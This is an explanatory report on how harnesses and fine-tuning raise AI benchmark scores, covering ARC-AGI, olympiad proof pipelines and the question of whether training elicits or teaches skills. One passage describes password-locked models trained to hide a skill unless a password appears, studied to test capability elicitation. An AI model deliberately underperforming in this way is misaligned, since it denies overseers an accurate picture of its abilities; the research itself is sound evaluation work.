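ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways a harness can undermine this. The harness's designer may know the exact games in the test, or may know only what such games are like and build in suitable strategies and tools. In either case, the score partly measures the designer's intelligence. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a harness that replays recorded human moves on the public games. An entry on its community leaderboard called the Human Intelligence Harness, which appears to be the same program, scored 95.3%.

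A minimal harness also makes companies' models easier to compare and tests them more like the human testers, who started without instructions or tools. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system shouldn't need task-specific help, and expects the best general ideas to be built into commercial models anyway, as chain of thought was.

OpenAI argues that the minimal harness tested Sol in conditions that never occur in use, because it discarded the model's private reasoning messages. OpenAI trains its models to reason in messages that stay in the conversation, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but its explanation fits the evidence, since Sol scored higher and wrote less when the harness kept its earlier reasoning.

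The strongest reply is that Sol could have written its plans down. The prompt in the official harness included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Astra used such notes well, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as shorthand for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. On this view, choosing what to write down is part of the skill, and Sol was bad at it. But a model whose reasoning has always been kept between turns has had little need to learn this.

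Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that testers should not use a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet also acknowledged that the comparison might not be equal when companies use different settings.

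This is a sensible line to draw when judging whether a model has passed a human baseline. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games, so anything Sol or Astra learned about the games came from the model's own play. The Standard score is still useful for showing how much a model depends on its company's memory features, and ARC Prize now reports both scores.

### Poetiq's loop on ARC-AGI-2

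Harnesses had already changed the ranking on the earlier puzzles. In late 2025 Poetiq put a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Such a loop generates candidate solutions, tests them and uses the failures to improve them until one gives the right output for all the solved examples in the puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025).

The solved examples make it possible to check a rule without an answer key, but a wrong rule may fit all of them and still fail on the test grid.

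| System on the semi-private tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 |

ARC Prize verified Poetiq's 54%, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the exact costs. Poetiq beat Deep Think, Google's own way of having Gemini 3 reason for longer, by nine points at two-fifths of the price, so higher spending doesn't fully explain the result. But Poetiq's system cost about 38 times as much as running Gemini 3 Pro once, and its score was still below the average person's 60%.

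Poetiq reported a similar improvement from using the harness with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. This suggests that the harness doesn't depend on a quirk of Gemini, but it is little evidence that the method works on other kinds of task. According to The Decoder, when a critic objected that the method might not carry over to real work, Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but that the wider system behind it was designed for general use.

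The models' training data may also have included puzzles in this format. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Deep Think used the benchmark's usual numbering of the colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. That familiarity would help Gemini 3 Pro with or without the loop, so it doesn't explain the 23-point rise. But it would make the comparison with people a little less equal, because they came to the puzzles without training.

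### Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, sets six problems that require complete proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a harness that solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three commercial models. Five complete solutions earn 35 of the 42 points, and the gold medal cutoff that year was 35.

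The harness uses no code, web search or other tools. It calls the same model repeatedly:

1. The model attempts a proof, under instructions that put rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It reviews its attempt and tries to improve it.
3. A fresh call with a different prompt checks the proof line by line and lists the errors and gaps, without trying to fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews that list and removes false complaints.
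5. The model revises the proof, which goes back for another check.

The harness accepts a proof only when it passes the check five times. If serious errors persist, the harness rejects the attempt, and the procedure can start again.

Part of the gain comes from giving the model more reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 per request, and on the first attempt it almost always used them all without finishing the problem. The second step lets it use up to 32,768 more.

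More computing isn't the whole explanation, though. In a separate evaluation by the group MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its own best one for marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%, all below the bronze-medal standard. Checking and repairing one proof evidently helped far more than choosing among 32 unfinished ones. Huang and Yang don't match the two methods' total computing, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

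Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the competition, so the problems can't have been in their training data. GPT-5 came out afterwards, so its training data might have included them. The models also worked under somewhat different conditions from the contestants, who have four and a half hours for three problems and can't start over with no memory of their earlier attempts.

A later test is more convincing because Huang and Yang had already published their code. MathArena ran the harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. Together they scored 94.5% and would have come third among 434 contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. The model outscored most contestants without the harness, but it needed the harness to rank near the top.

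The prompts tell the model to be rigorous, to admit when a proof is incomplete and to separate errors from gaps. They contain no mathematics that would help with a particular problem. So the skill to find the proofs must have come from the models, while Huang and Yang supplied the working method.

### Trying a harness on new tasks

A harness that contains the solution should fail when the task changes, so new tasks are the natural test of whether the model or the harness supplied the skill. But the best-known example is less clear than it looks.

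ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this clear evidence that a harness's success on games its designer has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

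The two scores don't support that conclusion. The researchers designed the harness using three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the others, so TR87 and BP35 were both new to them. The harness helped on TR87 but not on BP35, which is better evidence of uneven transfer than of no transfer. The result on TR87 suggests that Opus 4.6 had a latent ability that didn't show with the plain harness. The Duke harness let the model use Python to look things up in its own history, which is useful in many games.

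Several teams have found that scores on the public games are a poor guide to performance on unseen games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent developed mostly on ls20 and warns that only the private games can directly test how well it generalises. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which scores entries on hidden games, the third-placed entrant found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the result.

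Simple designs also did better on the hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the winning team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools hurt its model's performance and that letting the model improvise worked better. The third-placed entry included a system to generate and compare several candidate moves, but its best run had that system switched off.

ARC Prize has made a version of this test part of its rules. It accepts a new system's score only if the results on the public and semi-private sets differ by no more than 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Poetiq's 54% went through this kind of verification. Schema's 99.2% comes from the public games only, but Schema also helped on different games. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, which present short strings of symbols and hide the rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11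 with a basic harness. Schema therefore contains something more general than knowledge of ARC-AGI-3.

### Changing one part at a time

Testing a harness on new tasks can show that it is general, but not how much it contributes to the score. To measure that, testers have to change either the harness or the model while keeping the other fixed.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) reports an experiment of the first kind. An automatic process improved a harness while the harness was running GPT-5.4. The researchers then froze the harness and used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On tasks not used to improve the harness, Sonnet's score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. The gain is small, but the improvements evidently weren't specific to GPT-5.4.

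A weaker model may be unable to use the programs and notes that a stronger model writes. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a model called GLM built up a stock of these while solving 98% of a long series of ARC puzzles, but the stock did not help Qwen, a weaker model, on new puzzles. Qwen also solved fewer puzzles in the harness (18 of 100) than in a plain loop without memory (31), so in this case the harness could help only a model already able to use it.

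Zeng and colleagues tested Schema with different parts removed or changed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full harness scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the replay of past moves, to 59.2% without the search for routes, and to 58.8% when the model had to describe the rules in prose instead of code. Removing the check that stops a plan when a prediction fails caused the largest drop, to 52.4%. Without that check, 58% of the model's actions followed plans that no longer fitted the game.

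The Schema harness adds discipline, and it handles the search with a standard algorithm, so Opus 4.8 doesn't have to work through the search in its own reasoning. But the model still has to discover the rules and write the program itself.

Another check is to spend the same extra effort without the new feature. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) does this for systems that rewrite their own harness as they play, comparing them with a version that can keep refining its answers but can't change the harness. Without this control, a tester could credit the rewriting for a gain that came from more tries.

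### Harnesses written by stronger models

A harness can also pass knowledge from one AI model to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi compares this with a human baseline of 95.4, but that baseline isn't ARC Prize's and, more seriously, the human testers had no manuals. A fair comparison would give people the manuals too, and would then measure how well each side follows instructions.

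In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer four sets of theory-of-mind questions. Each strong model, or builder, saw the answers to 195 questions, 5% of the total. It could write prompts, rules or ordinary programs, test them on those questions and revise them. GPT-5.4-mini's parameters did not change.

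GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four sets with a plain prompt. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, raised that to 91.2%, compared with 61.9% for the larger GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt. All 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini raised its score, to an average of 76.3%. The study has no human baseline for these questions, so it doesn't report a model passing one, but it shows how a harness could make that happen.

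Qian and colleagues describe the gain as capability that passes from the builder to the weaker model, but they also write that harnesses mainly recover "latent competence" that the weaker model fails to use. For the highest scores, the first explanation is much closer to the truth, because ordinary code did most of the answering. In the run that scored 91.2%, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. A harness built by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% without ever calling GPT-5.4-mini.

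This was possible because some of the questions follow a pattern. In the BigToM set, many answers depend on whether a character saw something change, and the wording often indicates this, so a program can find the relevant words and apply a rule. GPT-5.5's harnesses scored 100% on BigToM, which shows that GPT-5.5 found the pattern but isn't evidence about whether GPT-5.4-mini understands other minds.

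Qian and colleagues infer latent competence from the finding that harnesses help most where the weaker model has the most room to improve. That would happen even if the model contributed nothing. Suppose a harness includes a program that gets 90% of the questions right by itself. Replacing a model's answers with the program's would raise a score of 50% by 40 points and a score of 75% by 15 points. The first gain is larger only because the starting score is lower, so this pattern isn't evidence of whether a harness brings out skill the model already had or supplies the skill itself.

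Some of the other runs do suggest that GPT-5.4-mini had skill of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a harness that scored 87.0%, although code answered only 46% of the questions. Even if the code made no mistakes, GPT-5.4-mini must have got at least roughly three-quarters of the remaining questions right, compared with about half of all the questions under the plain prompt. Unless the code happened to answer the hardest questions, better prompts and a fixed answer format helped the model use a skill it already had.

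Qian and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini write harnesses for itself. Its average rose to 70.6% in one programming environment and 65.6% in another, while harnesses written by other models averaged 75.4% and 80.2%. GPT-5.4-mini therefore got more than half of the average gain without a stronger model's help, but partly by writing code that answered the questions in its place.

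## Deciding whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, unlike prompts and harnesses, so when a fine-tuned model passes a human baseline, the training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Testers could judge which happened by the compute the training used, the number of parameters it changed, the number of examples it needed or the amount of information the model learned. Information is the best guide, but testers rarely measure it. A study of fiction writing shows how much the answer can differ depending on the measure.

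### Imitating novelists

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Writers and models wrote up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Both received the same prompt, with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the content. Readers saw a human text and an AI text without labels, and chose which was better written or closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with university degrees.

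The team first prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. It cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from the descriptions. It left out the passages the test was based on. The table shows how often readers chose the AI text.

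| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The published odds ratios make these preferences look stronger. The ratio for experts' judgement of style after fine-tuning is 8.16, but experts did not choose the AI text eight times as often as the human text. If they choose the AI text 74% of the time, the odds are about 2.85 to 1 for the AI text and 1 to 2.85 for the human text. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.85², or about 8.1. Reversing this calculation gives the table's percentages for prompted AI.

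General readers preferred the prompted AI's writing to the human writers' on quality, even without fine-tuning. With expert judges, fine-tuning took the AI from well below the human writers to slightly above them. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% is about 52% to 63%.

Fine-tuning may not account for all of the rise. The prompted results are averaged over three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned texts before readers saw them. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two conditions author by author, the AI's share of choices rose by a median of 34 points for style and 13 points for quality.

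### Trying a prompt first

If a prompt alone can match the fine-tuned model's performance, the model already had the skill, unless the prompt supplied it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give an example of this exception in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using French translation. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would effectively provide the skill.

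Failing to find a good prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, because the model may have a skill that prompting doesn't bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They knew each model had a hidden skill, so they could test whether fine-tuning recovered it without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.

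*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, compared fine-tuning with prompting on models of this kind. Prompts recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models in which it was hidden more robustly. The paper recommends fine-tuning, where possible, to get a trustworthy estimate of what a model can do.

A skill that researchers have hidden may be easier to recover than one a model has half learned from its training text. Greenblatt and colleagues partly address this concern by also building the password into models from the start of training, with broadly similar results. In the fiction study, then, the prompts' failure to satisfy expert readers is weak evidence that GPT-4o lacked the skill.

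### Compute spent

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving finished models and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Falling below 1% doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning elicited a skill rather than taught it.

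But fine-tuning can teach a model new facts even when it takes little compute. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 invented people, each with a random seven-digit phone number. The training takes almost no compute, yet the model can't have known any of the numbers beforehand. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a more realistic case, WebGPT. OpenAI used about 0.01% of the model's training compute to fine-tune it to answer questions with a web browser. Some of what it needed, such as how to work the browser, was probably new to it.

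Fine-tuning that uses more compute doesn't necessarily teach more, either. In the same survey, training a small model on a larger model's explanations used about 2.5% of the original compute, and fine-tuning on cleaned scientific and mathematical text used about 10%. Both would count as teaching under a 1% rule, but the percentages don't measure how much of the gain came from skills the models already had. They also depend on the size of the original training run. If that run had used ten times as much compute, the percentage for the same fine-tuning would be a tenth as large, even though the examples contained just as much information.

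The European Union uses a much higher compute threshold for a different purpose. The AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models, including documenting how they trained the models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

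The one-third rule is a poor test of whether a skill is new. Even the 10% case in the survey would fall well below it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer does the fine-tuning, the result counts as the same model, however much compute the fine-tuning takes. Two identical training runs can therefore have different legal results, which makes sense for assigning responsibility but has nothing to do with what the model learned.

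### Parameters changed

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's billions of parameters even when a much smaller change would have been enough, so it is more informative to know the fewest parameters that can produce the improvement. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured this by training small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The results fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so there is no obvious number of parameters at which elicitation ends and teaching begins.

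Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a method called TinyLoRA to make the change even smaller. It is a version of LoRA, a common technique that keeps a layer's table of weights *W* fixed and trains a small correction to it. Standard LoRA has to train at least three million parameters in a model with eight billion. TinyLoRA builds the correction from patterns already present in *W*:

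*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from splitting *W* into its main components, and each *P* is a fixed random table. Training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, each of which scales one *P*. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

Training 13 such parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each parameter takes up 16 bits, so the whole change fits in 208 bits. The 1,000 phone numbers would need about 23,000 bits, because a random seven-digit number takes log₂(10⁷), or about 23 bits. The 13 parameters could not store that list and could hardly hold much mathematics, so nearly all the mathematical knowledge must already have been in the model.

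It is less clear how much the model improved. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% before fine-tuning, a figure from an earlier study. In that comparison, training 13 parameters raises the score only to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The two starting scores may differ because of how the testers asked the questions or marked the answers. If so, much of the 15-point gain could have come from learning to answer in the expected way.

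The method did produce a clear gain on harder problems. Across six maths tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the full gain.

Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. But Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and one barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. If Qwen had seen similar problems, some of what the fine-tuning revealed was memory of them, which is a weaker basis for comparing the model with people, though it still wouldn't mean that the fine-tuning taught Qwen mathematics.

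The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions, the model reached only 83%. They argue that imitation forces a model to copy every detail of a solution, including its wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A small change that works is therefore good evidence of a latent skill, but failure may just reflect the training method.

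### Examples needed

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the performance that usually comes from expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved only slightly or got worse, although they became better at predicting the text of such solutions.

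One explanation is that the larger model already had most of the reasoning skill and learned from the 29 examples when to use it. Another is that the larger model had more parameters to train. The researchers tested the second explanation by training a LoRA adapter on the 32-billion-parameter model, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and still got substantial gains. The experiment doesn't rule out a third explanation, that larger models can learn new things from fewer examples.

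The number of examples and the number of parameters can also point to different conclusions. The maths result with 13 parameters looks like elicitation because the change to the model was tiny. But training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, each attempted four times in each of three passes. That makes 90,000 attempts, which looks like a lot of teaching compared with 29 examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments show a further problem with counting examples. They knew the skill was present in every case, but recovering it took one demonstration on some tasks and a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. A programming demonstration may contain hundreds of words, and a single example could contain an entire dictionary, while the answer to a four-option question contains at most two bits. To compare such cases, researchers need to measure how much a model learns from each example.

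### Information learned

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind. It relies on a link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts the right answers, the fewer bits it takes to record them. If the model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, an efficient code can record that answer in −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four.

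Suppose Alice has training questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model. For each question, Alice sends the answer in the shortest code that the model's current predictions allow. Both then train their copies on that answer before moving to the next question. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, so her message contained everything he needed to produce it.

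Some of that message is information the model never learned to predict. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers of the same kind. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here *b*ᵢ is the number of bits for training answer *i*, measured before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average number of bits per new answer.

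In a toy example, two models train on the same six questions, each with 16 possible answers. Model A already has the skill but hasn't been shown that the task calls for it. Model B has to learn the skill. The table shows each model's probability of answering each question correctly just before training on it.

| Question | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
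| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | | 18 |

After training, both models assign a probability of 1/2 to the right answer on new questions, so six new answers would take six bits to encode. The EDL is 10 − 6 = 4 bits for model A and 18 − 6 = 12 bits for model B. Both models started and finished with the same performance, but B had to learn three times as much from the training data. If B had seen 1,000 questions at four bits per answer before reaching one bit per answer, its EDL would have been 3,000 bits.

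The finished model has to predict new answers because it may have memorised the old ones. If the training answers are random and unrelated to the test answers, memorising them doesn't help with the test, and the expected EDL is zero. Memorising the phone numbers does help if the test uses differently worded questions to ask for the same 1,000 numbers. The model would then have learned about 23,000 usable bits, despite the tiny amount of compute.

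Drawing out a latent skill takes little information because the examples only have to show which of the model's existing skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example can show which kind of reply the task requires without teaching the model to add.

The way EDL grows with the number of examples also helps show whether training elicited a skill or taught it. When training elicits a skill, each extra example adds less than the one before. When it teaches a skill with many separate parts, the average information per example can rise at first, because the model can't do well on new questions until it has seen most of the parts. In a simplified model with 100 equally common parts, Donoway and colleagues calculate that the average peaks at about 179 examples. Learning the answer format can disturb this pattern early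 in training, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested the measure on several model families, using tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach much of the model's best performance.

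The strongest evidence that the measure separates revealing a skill from teaching it comes from an experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise. The researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication in one notation, then fine-tuned them on a task that needed the same skill. The earlier teaching cut the information needed for the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the learning pattern became typical of elicitation rather than teaching. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew that the second round of training drew on a skill the model already had.

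EDL has several limits:

- It depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same.
- It measures better prediction, which may come from understanding or from a superficial pattern.
- It has no fixed cut-off. The same training can also reveal one part of a skill and teach another.
- Donoway and colleagues developed it only for fine-tuning on example answers, so it doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, where people dispute whether large-scale training adds new skills at all.

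For reinforcement learning, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes rewarding answers at random. If a model still improves, the rewards can't have taught it which answers were right. This holds only if the researchers make every other training decision, such as when to stop, without checking the answers. The questions may still help by showing the model what kind of task to expect. If random rewards don't help, the model may already have the skill, because this training may be a poor way to bring it out.

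### What the tests say about the fiction writing

| Test | Evidence from the fiction study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute below 1% | At most $276 per author | Revealed |
| One-third rule | Far below the threshold | No new legal obligations |
| Parameters needed | Unknown | None |
| Examples | Hundreds or thousands of excerpts | Taught |
| Information learned | Not measured, with clues both ways | Quality mostly revealed, style uncertain |

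Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Even if GPT-4o cost a hundredth of that to train, $276 would be less than 0.06% of its training cost. Others could easily repeat the result at this cost, but fine-tuning could still have taught GPT-4o new facts about an author's style.

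Outsiders can't test how few parameters would have been enough, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's parameters. They could run this test by repeating the experiment on a model with public parameters.

The number of examples suggests that fine-tuning taught the skill. A typical book of 50,000 to 80,000 words yields about 75 to 320 excerpts, so Tony Tulathimutte's two books provided a few hundred examples at most, while Haruki Murakami's 22 provided well over a thousand. Most of the models also went through the excerpts three times. But models trained on authors with more text did not improve more, so the useful part of the training may have needed far fewer examples. This comparison is across different authors, though, and some styles may be harder to imitate. Training on 10, 100 and 1,000 excerpts by the same author would be a better test.

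The writing seems to have improved largely because fine-tuning removed bad habits. Before fine-tuning, an automatic detector identified 97% of the AI texts as machine-written, and expert readers tended to reject the texts it scored as most machine-like. Clichés explained about 16% of this link. After fine-tuning, the detector identified only 3%, and clichés no longer had a significant effect. GPT-4o probably already knew how to write without clichés, since its training text must have contained a lot of good prose. GPT-4's base model had also outscored the post-trained version on the medical questions, which suggests that post-training can hide a skill.

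The gain in style is harder to classify. The fine-tuning data showed each author's vocabulary, rhythms and subjects in far more detail than the 20 excerpts in the prompt, so it could have taught GPT-4o something new. But pretraining may have included many of the same books, in which case fine-tuning partly drew out what GPT-4o had already learned. The finished texts shared little wording with the original passages, so copying doesn't explain the result.

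To separate the two gains, researchers could run a control experiment in which they fine-tune GPT-4o on other novelists' books and then ask it to imitate Han Kang. If expert readers still preferred its writing for quality, the training would have removed general habits rather than taught it about one author. Any further gain in style from training on Han Kang's own books would show how much her text had contributed, but not whether GPT-4o had learned that style or recalled it.

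## Checking how much reasoning training has absorbed

Since late 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning (RL) to train models that reason at length before they answer, without being asked. If this training turned the old prompting tricks into default behaviour, people should have less to discover after a model's release. That seems to have happened for simple prompts. But harnesses still raise these models' scores, sometimes by a lot, and researchers disagree about whether RL only makes existing skills more reliable or also adds new ones.

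### o1-preview without Medprompt

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model of this kind, in September 2024. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested it in *From Medprompt to o1* on the questions Microsoft had used to test Medprompt a year earlier. With a plain prompt and no worked examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA and cost less to run than GPT-4 with Medprompt, which scored 90.2%.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the result. o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7% on 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which came out after o1-preview's training data ended.

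This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because o1-preview may have started from a better base model. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt, while the original GPT-4 scored 78.9%. General progress therefore accounts for some of the rise.

Adding Medprompt's techniques to o1-preview is a better test of whether they had become redundant. Five worked examples, which had helped GPT-4, lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. On other medical tests, examples usually made no difference or lowered scores. A more detailed task description helped slightly.

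Medprompt's voting step still raised the score on every test. But running o1-preview on MedQA with five votes per question cost about $500, while GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and scored about 92%. It is unclear how much voting added on MedQA, because Nori and colleagues report 96% for o1-preview both with a plain prompt and, in their cost comparison, with five votes.

MedQA also leaves little room to measure further gains. o1-preview scored 96%, missing only about 51 questions, so no prompt could have added more than four points. Google researchers had also found that some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. The limited room for improvement doesn't explain why worked examples lowered the score, so that drop is more informative than the small gain from the detailed prompt.

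OpenAI's guidance for o1 advised users not to ask for step-by-step reasoning, since the model already does this and the instruction can make it do worse. A prompt could still change how long the model reasoned. Nori and colleagues tried one prompt that described an emergency and demanded an answer as quickly as possible. Another told the model to take all the time it needed and that the user would be "very sad" about a hasty mistake. The second prompt produced more reasoning and generally more correct answers. By 2026, users could set the amount of reasoning directly, as ARC Prize did when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

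### Programming contests

OpenAI's report *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-made strategy with further training. The company first built o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. The IOI splits each problem into subtasks and counts a contestant's best submission on each. For every subtask, OpenAI's strategy worked as follows:

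1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote random test inputs, along with programs to check that those inputs were valid.
3. The harness ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs and grouped the ones whose outputs all matched.
4. It ranked the groups, using the contest's public tests, the model-written tests and a learned estimate of quality.
5. It submitted the best candidates, up to 50 per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

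OpenAI then tested an early version of o3 without this strategy. This model had more RL training. The table shows ratings from simulated contests on the website Codeforces, whose ratings work much like those in chess.

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi: o1 with extra RL on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
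| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-made strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, three times as much as extra training on programming had added to o1's. Most of the 407 points came from simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests. But o3's rating was 510 points higher than that of o1-ioi with the full strategy.

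The IOI results help explain why. o1-ioi entered the 2024 contest under the contestants' rules and scored 213 of 600 points, close to the middle of the field. Fifty randomly chosen candidates would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had already written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but its selection strategy failed to pick them out.

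o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions each. It had learned to check some of its own work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their outputs on small cases. OpenAI's engineers had built a similar kind of check by hand for o1-ioi, so this is good evidence that training can absorb part of a harness.

OpenAI still sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most reasoning, so the result doesn't show that o3 needed no help. The report gives no score for o3 with the old strategy, which might have raised its result further.

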